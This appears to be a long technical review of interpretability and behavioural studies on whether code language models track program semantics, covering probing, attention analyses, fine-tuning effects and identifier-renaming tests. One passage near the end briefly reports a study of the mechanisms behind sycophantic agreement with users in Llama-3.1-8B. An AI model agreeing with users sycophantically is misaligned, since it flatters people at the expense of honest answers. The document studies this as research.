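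| Meaning of the operations | `turnRight`, then `move`, starting north | Linear probe | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One square east, facing east | 63.2% | 79.1% | 82.3% |
| Left and right swapped | One square west, facing west | 57.3% | 76.7% | 80.6% |
| All five reassigned | One square north, facing west | 53.1% | 66.7% | 76.1% |

The new probes did worse every time, and Jin and Rinard conclude that the vectors contain more than a record of the text.

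The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Under the original meanings, two of the five operations turn the robot. After the full reassignment, four of them do, so its direction changes more often and is harder for a probe to predict. Swapping left and right keeps the difficulty about the same, but lowers the scores by only 1.7 to 5.9 points. That drop could underestimate what the model represents, since a probe can get the swapped path by mirroring the original one.

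The output grids also complicate the result because they show where the robot ended up, so vectors that merely contained a copy of them would already favour the original meanings. Jin and Rinard also replaced the output grids with empty ones and gave the model the original programs to read. In that version, the advantage over the swapped meanings shrank to 0.7 points or less for every probe, while the advantage over the full reassignment remained between 4 and 15 points. The model had never seen such prompts in training, which may have disrupted it. Still, the evidence that it tracks the robot's state is weaker than a score of 82.3% suggests.

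Jin and Rinard's "semantic probing intervention" changes the probe's labels, not the model. They didn't alter a vector to see whether the model would write a different program, so their experiment shows at most that the model encodes the robot's state. Wu and colleagues' patching, by contrast, shows that their model uses the values it copies. The Karel programs in Jin and Rinard's study also run straight through, without loops or conditions. Neither study tested programs in which the state determines which operation comes next.

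### Can a model learn meaning from text alone?

Jin and Rinard set out to reject the hypothesis that models trained only to predict the next token don't model what programs do. The hypothesis draws on *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), which argues that a system trained only on the form of a language cannot learn its meaning.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between a text and something outside language. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They argue that it would fail because code alone doesn't contain information about how to execute it, and that more code of the same kind wouldn't help.

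They concede that real Java code includes unit tests, which specify what a piece of code should return for a given input, and that a model could conceivably learn meaning from these tests. But they think its developer would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret them.

Jin and Rinard's experiment is mainly evidence against that last claim. Every program in their training text came with five pairs of inputs and outputs, and every program in Wu and colleagues' came with its answer, so neither model learned from code alone. But neither team built in a way to recognise these examples, and both models learned to use them through ordinary next-token prediction. The experiments don't show whether code on GitHub contains enough such examples for a language as rich as Java, where most functions don't come with five of them.

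In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked what an ideal learner could learn from such tests. The learner can test any finite number of times whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It must then represent each expression so that a second procedure, without running any tests, can tell whether any two are equal in any context.

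This is always possible if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, a property Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. The learner goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and represents each one by the first expression equal to it. In plain arithmetic, `2+6`, `4+4` and `8` would all get the same representation. Python isn't strongly transparent, because `x + 6` is 8 after `x = 2` and 9 after `x = 3`.

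For languages without this property, Merrill and colleagues prove that the learner sometimes can't succeed. Their example uses programs like this one:

```python
def leq() -> bool:
    return n < M
print(leq())
```

Each program has an actual number in place of `n`. `M` is the same in all of them, but the learner doesn't know its value, which may be infinite. The learner has to represent `leq()` and `True` so that the second procedure can tell when they are equal. Suppose the learner has checked values of `n` up to 1,000, and `leq()` equaled `True` every time. `M` could be infinite, or it could be 1,001, in which case `leq()` is false when `n` is 2,000. However many values the learner checks, `M` could still be either infinite or a finite number larger than all of them.

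The theorem limits real models less than it might seem to. The learner fails because `M` is hidden, and a human programmer with the same evidence would fail too. To succeed, the learner must also make no mistakes, however long the context. If `n` has a known maximum, the learner can find out all it needs about `M` by binary search. The theorem covers only some languages in which values depend on context, so it doesn't conflict with a transformer learning to trace `z` to 8.

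Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether trained models learn meaning less well when it depends on context. They trained a model similar to GPT-2 on pairs of logical expressions with the same truth value, written as `a=b`. A probe on the model's vectors then correctly identified whether two new expressions were equivalent 98.8% of the time. When they changed the language so that an expression's value could depend on its surroundings, accuracy fell to 79.9%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

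The choice of training pairs had an even larger effect. With only `a=b` pairs, the probe did no better than guessing, even in the transparent language. Adding trivial pairs such as `a=a` raised its accuracy to 92.7%, and also adding the reversed pairs `b=a` raised it to 98.8%. Whether this model learned anything about meaning depended on pairs that a human reader would consider redundant.

### Why variable dependencies may come late

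In *Syntax vs. Semantics*, Zhao and Du (2026) propose an explanation for why models learn grammar before they learn to connect variables. They use "semantics" to mean variable dependencies, the links between each use of a variable and the place that defines it. They use "syntax" to mean frequent local patterns, such as those involving `=` and `;`. They therefore compare grammar with one part of static semantics, and leave out most of what a program does when it runs.

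The argument has two parts. Zhao and Du first assume that the loss is much more sensitive to changes in the parameters that handle syntax, so that early training mostly adjusts those. They then show how attention can lock in that early lead. An attention head gives each position a score s, and softmax turns the scores into weights A that add up to 1. If L is the loss, the gradient for the score of a variable's definition is

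∂L/∂s_def = A_def × (∂L/∂A_def − Σ_k A_k ∂L/∂A_k)

where the sum runs over all the positions that the head can attend to. Training changes each score in proportion to its gradient. Because A_def multiplies everything else, a definition that gets almost no attention also gets almost no gradient, however useful it would be.

Suppose a head can attend to only two positions, the definition and an `=` sign. More weight on the definition would lower the loss at a rate of 1, and weight on the `=` makes no difference:

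| Lead of `=` over the definition | Weight on the definition | Gradient for the definition's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (−1 + 0.5) = −0.25 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 × (−1 + 0.0025) ≈ −0.0025 |

The definition is equally useful in both rows, but the gradient is about 100 times smaller in the second row. Each further point of lead divides the gradient by about 2.7. The head can start learning the dependency only once its attention to the `=` weakens. Zhao and Du argue that this is why the ability appears suddenly after a long delay.

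In experiments on small transformers trained on made-up code such as `LET v1 = 5; RETURN v1`, blocking the gradients from syntactic tokens made the models learn variable dependencies sooner, and adding noise to the gradients from variables delayed this learning. All the experiments used the same random seed, so it's unclear how much the timing would vary between runs.

The formula applies to any position that a head ignores, syntactic or semantic, so an ignored bracket would receive just as little gradient. The claim that models learn syntax first therefore depends on the assumption about sensitivity. Zhao and Du tested that assumption on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a code language model. A small change to its parameters raised the loss by about 1.4 in syntactic directions and by less than 0.2 in semantic ones. But the model had already finished training, and the assumption is about the start of training.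 Wu and colleagues' model doesn't fit the account neatly either, because before variable binding it mainly learned a positional shortcut, not punctuation.

Zhao and Du also used the theory to design a new training objective. They added a penalty to the usual loss:

λ × Σ_h max(0, η − (s_def − s_other))

Here s_def is head h's score for the definition, s_other is its average score for a sample of distracting positions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero once s_def exceeds s_other by the margin η. Otherwise it pushes the definition's score up directly, and the push doesn't weaken as the definition's attention weight shrinks. The researchers applied the penalty to the eight heads that already attended most from uses to definitions, and continued training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B on code. The test was to fill in a missing variable name, as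 in `return a + <VAR>`.

| Model and language | Before training | Ordinary training | Best other method | Zhao and Du's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 0.335 | 0.343 | 0.351 | 0.362 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.323 | 0.333 | 0.344 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 0.890 | 0.893 | 0.903 | 0.909 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.884 |

Zhao and Du's new method gained 1.9 to 4.0 points, more than twice as much as ordinary training in every row of the results, but the best of the four other methods they tried came within 0.4 to 1.1 points of it. Their version of the usual loss also weighted variable tokens five times as heavily as other tokens, so the attention penalty may not account for the whole gain. When they trained on one language and tested on the other, the gains were only 0.2 to 0.8 points.

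Disabling the same eight heads in the original models lowered their scores by 3.3 to 7.0 points, so the models use them. The largest drop was for Llama on Python, where disabling eight random heads also lowered the score by 4.0 points.

Even as a measure of variable dependencies, the objective is rough. To label the training data, Zhao and Du treated the first occurrence of each name as its definition and every later occurrence as a use. Take this program:

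```python
x = 1
x = 2
print(x)
```

The rule trains the attention heads at `print(x)` to attend to the first line, although the program prints 2, the value `x` gets on a later line. Testing whether the model can fill in a missing variable name doesn't expose this mistake, because the name is `x` whichever line supplies its value.

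## Where syntax and meaning appear in the layers, and what fine-tuning changes

Zhao and Du's theory concerns the order in which a model learns grammar and variable dependencies. A similar idea about trained models is that early layers handle syntax and later ones handle meaning, much as a compiler parses a program before analysing it. Studies of ordinary code models place syntax in different layers, however, so the layer at which a completion forms may not be a reliable clue to the knowledge behind it. These studies also mostly show what information the vectors encode, not whether the models use it.

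### Probing for syntax trees and dependencies

In *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained probes on four small code models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5), and later added StarCoder, CodeLlama 7B and CodeT5+. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are encoders, which read a program in both directions. CodeLlama and StarCoder are decoders, which attend only to earlier tokens.

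Two of the tasks use a program's syntax tree, which groups its tokens into expressions, statements and blocks. In one, the probe decides whether two pieces of code belong to the same small part of the tree. In the other, it labels each token by its role in context. For example, an opening parenthesis has one label in an `if` condition and another in a function call.

Other tasks test static semantics, in the form of relations between statements:

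```python
def f(a, b):
    a = a - 1
    if a > 10:
        b = a + b
    return b
```

- Data dependence: the condition `a > 10` uses the value that `a = a - 1` sets.
- Control dependence: `b = a + b` runs only if the condition is true.
- Control flow: `return b` can run directly after either the condition or `b = a + b`.

Ma and colleagues used a score where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect answers. On the task with two pieces of code, scores passed 0.7, and the four small models did best in layers 2 to 4 of 12. CodeLlama, StarCoder and CodeT5+ did best in layers 4 and 5, although CodeLlama and StarCoder improved a lot again in the last layer. Token roles, by contrast, generally became easier to read in deeper layers. So even within this study, where syntax appears depends on which part of syntax the probe has to predict.

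Of the three relations between statements, control dependence was the easiest for the probes to detect and control flow the hardest. The larger models had no clear advantage over the small ones. The probes were small neural networks that could do some of the parsing themselves, so the differences between layers are more informative than the absolute scores.

Ma and colleagues also counted the attention heads that give more attention to related tokens than to all other tokens combined. On Java programs, 423 of CodeLlama's heads did this for control flow, but none did for control dependence, the relation that probes detected best. The control-flow heads may just attend to nearby text, since a statement usually runs right after the one above it. Either way, attention patterns were a poor guide to what the probes could detect.

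### Variable types in three languages

In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo (2025) studied three general-purpose models, Llama 2 7B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 2.8B. In each model, they found attention heads that attend from a variable's name to its type in all of the study's generated Python, Java and Go programs.

Java puts the type before the name (`int x`), but Python and Go put it after (`x: int` and `var x int`). All three models are decoders, so in Python and Go a head can find the type only from a later use of `x`, probably through a two-step copy like the one in OpenAI's sparse model.

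A probe trained on one language usually identified variable types in the other two with at least 95% accuracy. The lowest accuracy was 72%, for a probe trained on Go and tested on Java in Pythia. North and colleagues conclude that the models represent variable types the same way in each language.

They then switched off the heads and tested the same probes again. Every probe had scored 100% on its own language before this.

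| Model, with the heads switched off | Python probe on Python | Java probe on Java | Go probe on Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 55% | 85% | 40% |
| GPT-J 6B | 30% | 95% | 85% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44% | 98% | 91% |

Java may have lost the least because the type is right next to the name, where other heads can easily attend to it. That doesn't explain Go's high scores in GPT-J and Pythia. North and colleagues suggest that models might translate all code into something like Python internally. That would make Python depend most on these heads, but in Llama 2, Go lost more than Python.

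The probes were trained on vectors from the unaltered models, so some of the loss may come from changes unrelated to types. Training new probes on the altered models would show how much information was left. North and colleagues measured the probes' outputs, not the models' predictions, so the experiment doesn't establish that the models use these types to complete code. Their abstract also mentions function scope, but they tested only variable types and left scope to future work.

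### Do the middle layers leave syntax behind?

In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, Yin, Gu and Shen (2025) trained a linear probe on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to predict each token's node type in the syntax tree. The probe was most accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate at layer 9 of 32 in Llama and layer 36 of 64 in Qwen, after which its accuracy recovered towards the output.

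Yin and colleagues also tested whether functions that do the same thing have similar vectors. Some pairs differed only in their variable names, and others solved the same problem in two languages. Similarity was at or near its highest in layers 8–15 of Llama and 31–43 of Qwen, which include the low points for syntax. They call these "concept layers" and argue that they represent what code does, before later layers turn this back into the grammar of one language.

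Comparing functions across languages gives better evidence than comparing them after renaming variables, because renaming leaves most of a function's tokens unchanged. However, the similarity scores cover only matching functions, so they don't rule out that two sorting functions have similar vectors in layer 10 simply because any two functions do. Yin and colleagues also got good results using these layers to detect functions that do the same thing, which requires telling matching functions from others.

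Their interventions instead tested whether the models needed neurons that seemed specific to one language to write code in it. Silencing 315 Go neurons in Llama cut its success on Go problems from 34.8% to 4.3%, while Python only fell from 46.3% to 44.5%. These neurons clearly matter for writing Go, but they could be supplying its grammar, the names in its libraries or its usual idioms. The effect was less specific in some other cases. Silencing Llama's Python neurons cut JavaScript from 40.9% to 9.2%. In Qwen, silencing the Python neurons cut Python from 76.8% to 43.9%, but silencing the same number of random neurons cut it to 54.9%.

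Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, tested whether syntax is located in the same place in two code models of similar size, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. For each of 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, Wilam wrote some prompts that use a keyword such as `for` in its normal role and others that put the same word in a comment, string or variable name. Wilam counted a neuron as specific to the construct if it was active on every prompt of the first kind but not on every prompt of the second.

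The share of such neurons peaked around layers 17–19 of 28 in Qwen, but at layers 6–7 of 32 in DeepSeek. The ranking of constructs by share was more similar between the two models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. So results about a construct may apply to another model even when the layer numbers differ.

Wilam also found that nine Rust words related to types and traits, including `Copy`, `Eq` and `Debug`, shared many neurons in Qwen, and interprets this as a semantic grouping that isn't visible in the syntax. A trait in Rust defines what a type can do. But Rust programmers often write `Copy`, `Eq` and `Debug` together in the same list, which could explain some of the overlap. The grouping didn't appear in DeepSeek.

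### Relations that attention seems to miss

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, are much more pessimistic. They studied encoder, decoder and encoder-decoder models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They counted two tokens as linked if an attention head assigned more than 5% of one token's attention to the other, and compared these links with the relations in the program. Even the best heads recovered only 30–40% of the syntactic relations and about half of the data-flow relations.

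Earlier work had set the threshold at 30%, which Anand and colleagues say excludes more than 99.5% of attention values. Because a head's attention from each token adds up to 100%, at most three tokens can receive more than 30%, so a token with five syntactic relatives could never be linked to all of them. The links that remain are often to the next token, which is nearly always a syntactic relative, so precision looks high even though recall is low. With a threshold of 5%, up to 19 tokens can qualify.

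Changing the threshold can reverse a conclusion about layers. Wan and colleagues (2022) used a 30% threshold and the heads with the best precision, and concluded that the last two layers encode syntax better. Anand and colleagues used a 5% threshold and the heads with the best balance of precision and recall, and found that encoders got worse in their deeper layers.

Their main claim is that the models don't encode relations between syntactic tokens and identifiers. For example, an attention head in CodeBERT attends from `if` to the related word `is`, but not to the variable being tested. To measure this, they counted the links they would have to add or remove to turn a head's attention pattern into the program's syntax graph. The count was 1.5 to 2 times as large when they included relations with identifiers.

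That is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a head captures a fraction f of the n added relations, its number of errors changes by n(1 − 2f), because each relation it misses adds an error and each one it captures no longer counts as a false link. The number of errors therefore rises whenever f is below one half. The heads recovered only 30–40% of syntactic relations overall, so their errors would have risen even if they captured identifier relations as often as any others.

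Anand and colleagues also examined the vectors, using a method that groups them by label without training a classifier. They used it to predict how far apart a keyword and an identifier are in the syntax tree, a distance that differs between `if x:` and `if x == y:`. In CodeT5's last layer, accuracy averaged 61% over five equally common distances, where guessing would give 20%, so the vectors contain some of this information but not all of it. They also conclude that larger models encode syntax worse, yet CodeGen, their largest model, averaged 61% too.

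### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement about layers comes from comparing different measurements. These are some of the results on syntax:

| Study | What it tried to read | Method | Where it was clearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Whether two pieces of code belong together | Small neural network | Layers 2–5 |
| Ma and colleagues | A token's role in its context | Small neural network | Deeper layers |
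| Yin and colleagues | A token's type of syntax node | Linear probe | Earliest layers, with a recovery near the output |
| Wilam, Qwen | Whether a word is really a keyword | Neurons above a threshold | Layers 17–19 |
| Wilam, Qwen | Whether a word is really a keyword | Linear probe | Almost equal in all layers |

The labels probably explain part of the difference between Ma's and Yin's results for single tokens. The word `for` nearly always begins a loop, so a probe can label it from the token alone, which early layers still represent directly. To tell a parenthesis in a condition from one in a function call, the model first has to collect information from other tokens. The type of probe also matters, because a linear probe may lose accuracy in the middle layers even if the information is still there in a form that a more flexible probe can read. The low point in Yin and colleagues' results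 is therefore good evidence that the representation changes, but not that the model has discarded syntax.

Wilam's results depend on the method, even with the same model and prompts. The linear probes scored 97.6–99.7% in every layer of Qwen, so they found no special band of layers for syntax. The band appears only when a neuron has to pass an activation threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.1, almost no neurons were specific to a construct. Typical activation sizes can differ between models and layers, so applying the same threshold to both models could explain some of the gap between Qwen and DeepSeek.

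Wilam also silenced the neurons specific to each construct in Qwen, on Python prompts, to test whether the model uses them. For `import`, `try`, `while` and `assert`, this lowered the probability of the target token more when the word was a real keyword than when it wasn't, and the difference was clearer than with random neurons. But the effects were small. For `import`, the difference was 0.054 in log-probability, or about 5% of the probability. For `break`, silencing random neurons had a larger effect. Constructs with few specific neurons showed no effect, although probes could still recognise them more than 97% of the time.

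Anand and colleagues think that poor encoding of syntax prevents models from working out which path a program takes, but they didn't intervene on the models either. Information about a condition might also reach a later token through several heads and intermediate positions, even if no single head links the two. In a decoder such as CodeLlama, `if` can't attend to the condition that follows it, so this information would have to move forwards from the condition to later tokens.

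### What fine-tuning does to the readable information

Anand and colleagues also report that fine-tuned models encode syntax worse than the models they came from, but their detailed results suggest that this depends on the training. One comparison is between CodeT5 before and after fine-tuning to summarise code in English. The other is between CodeRL and the larger CodeT5 model it started from. CodeRL was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others, in this case based on whether the generated code passed tests. The figures below are last-layer accuracies, averaged over the labels.

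| Relation | CodeT5 | After summarisation training | Larger CodeT5 | CodeRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between keyword and identifier | 61% | 53% | 59% | 57% |
| Keyword and identifier in the same syntactic unit | 83% | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Data flow between identifiers | 78% | 73% | 82% | 78% |

Summarisation training lowered all three by 5 to 12 points. CodeRL lost only 2 to 4 points, and at layer 12 it was within 2 points of its parent on every task. CodeRL generates code considerably better than its parent, but reinforcement learning did not make these relations easier to read.

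An earlier study, *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models* (2023), compared UniXcoder before and after fine-tuning it to find code that matches an English query. A probe's accuracy at matching programs with their syntax trees barely changed, from 95.6% to 95.1%. Accuracy at predicting a standard complexity measure based on the number of branches and loops fell from 89.8% to 62.2%. A search tool doesn't need to count branches, so that information may have become less useful.

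The same study fine-tuned UniXcoder for five tasks and compared how each layer arranged the same programs before and after. The bottom nine of 12 layers stayed similar in every case. The top two changed most, except in code completion, where even the top layer stayed fairly similar, probably because completing a line resembles the model's original training. Continued training on code may therefore change a model less than fine-tuning it for classification or search, though UniXcoder is tiny by current standards.

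Fine-tuning can also make syntax easier to read from a model's vectors. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues, 2025) sorted the vectors in CodeBERT's last layer into 350 clusters and tested whether the tokens in each cluster had the same syntactic label. The alignment score rose from 0.719 before fine-tuning to 0.869 after training to label syntax, but fell to 0.611 after training to detect compilation errors and 0.485 after training to recognise programming languages.

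The score exaggerates the last fall. It averages the share of clusters that match a label and the share of labels that match a cluster. For the language task, Sharma and colleagues used labels from six languages, which made it much harder for a high share of labels to match a cluster. The share of clusters that matched a label fell only from 94% to 84%.

### New mechanisms or stronger old ones?

A change in a probe's accuracy doesn't show whether fine-tuning has built a new mechanism. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) investigated this question with interventions on Llama-7B and three fine-tuned versions of it. The models had to remember which object was in which box. For example, after "The apple is in Box F" and six similar statements, they had to complete "Box F contains the".

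In Llama-7B, they found a circuit of 72 attention heads that works in four steps:

1. Some heads collect information about each statement at the earlier mention of the box.
2. Others use this to identify the position of the right object.
3. A third group carries that position to the end of the prompt.
4. The last group looks up the position and copies the object.

Wu and colleagues' model instead copied the value itself from line to line.

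Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, replacing the output of all the other heads with an average.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Full model | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, through small added matrices | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

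The original heads account for most, but not all, of the fine-tuned models' performance. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in the two arithmetic models, they found about 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. The additional heads had the same functions as the original ones.

To find out which step had improved, they copied the outputs of attention heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B on the same prompt. Copying the outputs of the heads that look up the object raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy. Llama-7B could use another model's vectors, which is strong evidence that fine-tuning kept the same internal format.

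The experiment left every feed-forward layer in place, so it can't rule out new mechanisms there. The objects also never moved, whereas a program can change a variable many times. None of the three models had received further training on code. The comparison closest to code completion is still the one between Llama 2 and CodeLlama, where some of the same heads close parentheses in both models. Copying the output of L30H0 from CodeLlama into Llama 2 on lines that need four parentheses would directly test whether that head caused the improvement.

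Studies of other behaviours also suggest that further training often strengthens mechanisms a model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B for their tendency to agree with users. The two versions shared seven of their ten most important early heads and nine of their ten most important late ones, but the tuned version's ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect that they had in the base model. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that internal directions associated with incorrect programs also survive instruction tuning.

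Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained a single sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a vector into a few active features, on vectors from every stage so that each feature kept its meaning. The largest changes were in the late layers and mostly involved formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the markers around equations.

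Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised the share of correct answers in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, close to the 17.5% that reinforcement learning achieved. Accuracy changed much less when answers were scored regardless of format, so the model could already solve many of these problems but didn't present the answers as required. Du and colleagues looked at 29 problems that a related model got right only after reinforcement learning. The original version of that model solved each one at least once in 64 attempts.

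After another 2,000 training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. A brief round of reinforcement learning that mainly changes formatting is therefore weak evidence of what a code model could learn from a longer round, especially if the longer round's reward depends on running the code.

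## Tests that separate names, syntax and program behaviour

Probes and interventions need a model's weights, which the makers of the strongest commercial models don't publish, but researchers can still test those models by their output. They write inputs for which relying on the names leads to a different answer than following the program, then check which answer the model gives.

There are two main designs. Both can start from this program, which prints 8:

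```python
a = 5
b = 3
total = a + b
print(total)
```

A text-edit test keeps the behaviour fixed and changes the text, for example by renaming a variable:

```python
a = 5
b = 3
difference = a + b
print(difference)
```

This still prints 8, and a model that answers 2 has probably gone by the word `difference`. A rule-change test keeps the text fixed and changes the language:

```
New rule: x + y subtracts y from x

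a = 5
b = 3
total = a + b
print(total)
```

The program now prints 2, and a model that answers 8 is using the meaning `+` has in nearly all its training code.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues (2023) ran an early rule-change test in Python. They started programs with a line such as `len, print = print, len`, after which `len` displays text and `print` measures length. Models kept using both names in the usual way, and some became more confident in the mistake as they got larger. Hooda and colleagues (2024) made small edits that change a program's behaviour. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) gives flipping branches as an example, and *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) reports that models handled control flow, data flow and names inconsistently after such edits.

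### Renaming every identifier

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, renamed the identifiers in two sets of programs in four ways:

- Placeholders, such as `class1` and `var1`.
- Look-alikes, made of characters that are hard to tell apart by eye.
- Words from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd`.
- Misleading names, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers.

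ClassEval contains whole Python classes with descriptive names, typically about eight characters long. LiveCodeBench contains solutions to programming contest problems, where names are typically about two characters long. One task was to summarise the code. GPT-4o graded the summaries on a five-point scale, and Le and colleagues converted the grades to a 0–100 scale.

| Model | ClassEval classes, original | Renamed | LiveCodeBench, original | Renamed |
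|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 | 58.7 | 73.4 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 | 72.1 | 87.7 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 | 76.7 | 83.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 | 66.4 | 77.5 | 78.2 |

One of the classes implements the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognised the game with the original names, but after renaming it described the grid updates line by line and never mentioned Minesweeper. A summary should say what code is for, but in ordinary software that information is often only in the names. The large drops on ClassEval therefore show how much the names contributed, not that the models misread the code. In contest solutions, the algorithm usually reveals the purpose, and scores fell by only about 3 points on average.

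Predicting a program's output is a better test, because names have no effect on it. Le and colleagues selected the more complex programs, 37 from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and ran each model five times. These are the percentages of correct first answers on LiveCodeBench:

| Model | Original | Placeholders | Look-alikes | Unrelated words | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
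| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

All 16 scores fell, but only 6 fell by ten points or more. On ClassEval, 15 of 16 scores fell, only one of them by more than ten points. Each ClassEval program counts for 2.7 points.

If the models were inferring the output from what the names mean, misleading names should have hurt performance most. On LiveCodeBench, misleading names hurt all four models less than look-alike names did, and they lowered GPT-4o's score by only 0.6 points. Look-alike names make variables hard to tell apart, which would also slow down a person tracing the program. Part of the drop probably comes from losing track of variables rather than from losing the meaning of their names.

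Memory of published programs may explain another part. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs that led to different outputs, and counted how often a model still gave the old output. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 programs with the original names, 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. DeepSeek V3 never gave the old output on this benchmark, and it also lost the least from renaming overall. A model can thus use a familiar name to recall an answer without learning anything from the name about what the code does.

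### Finding the same fault twice

Programmers more often ask a model to find a fault than to predict an output. Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, tested whether models can still find a fault after harmless edits. An earlier version had the title *How Accurately Do Large Language Models Understand Code?* The procedure had four steps:

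1. Take 637 Python and 670 Java programs, each with a description of what it should do.
2. Insert one fault, for example by changing `range(n)` to `range(n+1)`.
3. Give a model the program and the description, and ask for the number of the faulty line. Discard any fault that no model finds.
4. Edit each program in which the model found the fault, without affecting its behaviour, and ask the same model again with no record of its first answer.

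This produced 750,013 tasks for ten models, from Qwen2.5-Coder 7B to Claude Sonnet 4.5. After the edits, the models missed 78% of the faults they had found before. They still found 29.0% of those faults after misleading changes to variable names, 25.6% after misleading comments and 20.4% after edits adding dead code, which never runs or has no effect.

The 78% figure probably overstates the effect of the edits. Suppose a model identifies the faulty line in each program on 40% of its attempts. Step 3 keeps only the programs where it succeeded, but a second attempt at those programs would again succeed only 40% of the time. The model would then seem to lose 60% of the faults it had found, even if nothing had been edited. The procedure doesn't retest the unedited programs, so it can't measure this effect. The effect could be large, since even Claude Sonnet 4.5 found only 32% to 59% of the Python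 faults, depending on their type.

The models also had to give the faulty line's number, in programs that averaged about 250 lines. Dead code and extra comments push the faulty line down the file, so a model that recognises the right statement can still fail by miscounting. Miscounting might also explain why 56% of the faults that models located correctly were in the first quarter of the program and 6% were in the last.

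Comparisons between edited versions are more reliable, because the selection in step 3 affects all of them. Average accuracy in Python fell from 42.9% to 29.3% as the number of edits in a program rose from one to eight. This shows that irrelevant text distracts the models, but changing variable names reduced accuracy the least.

Haroon and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that places queens on a chessboard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the bug, a loop that stopped one row early. After they renamed a function and a variable and added a misleading comment, the model missed the bug and flagged `result.append(list())` instead. That line adds an empty list to the results, which would look suspicious to many readers.

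### Is renamed code just unusual?

Programmers choose names to inform readers, and readers rely on them. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (Shen, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which descriptive names helped programmers find faults faster and misleading cues led them to wrong first interpretations. Models may do worse on renamed code simply because it is unlike the code they learned from.

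Execution doesn't depend on names, so a model that follows the program has everything it needs even when the names are strange. But this doesn't explain why the model fails, because strange text could make a program harder to trace even for a model that ignores what the names mean.

Shen and colleagues used two kinds of new names to separate the effect of a name's strangeness from the effect of its meaning. They gave some programs placeholders such as `var0` and others ordinary names borrowed from a different program. If strangeness were the main problem, placeholders should do at least as much harm as borrowed names.

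In one test, the models had to choose which of two descriptions matched a piece of code. The wrong description was of the program that had supplied the borrowed names. Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and GPT-4o-mini chose correctly about 99% of the time with the original names. Placeholders lowered their accuracy by at most 0.4 points, while borrowed names lowered it by 20 to 25. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 93% to 81% with placeholders and to 52% with borrowed names, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

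Another test used code completion. The models got the first lines of a HumanEval function, without the description of the problem, and had to write the rest. These are the percentages of functions that passed the tests:

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Borrowed names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
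| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

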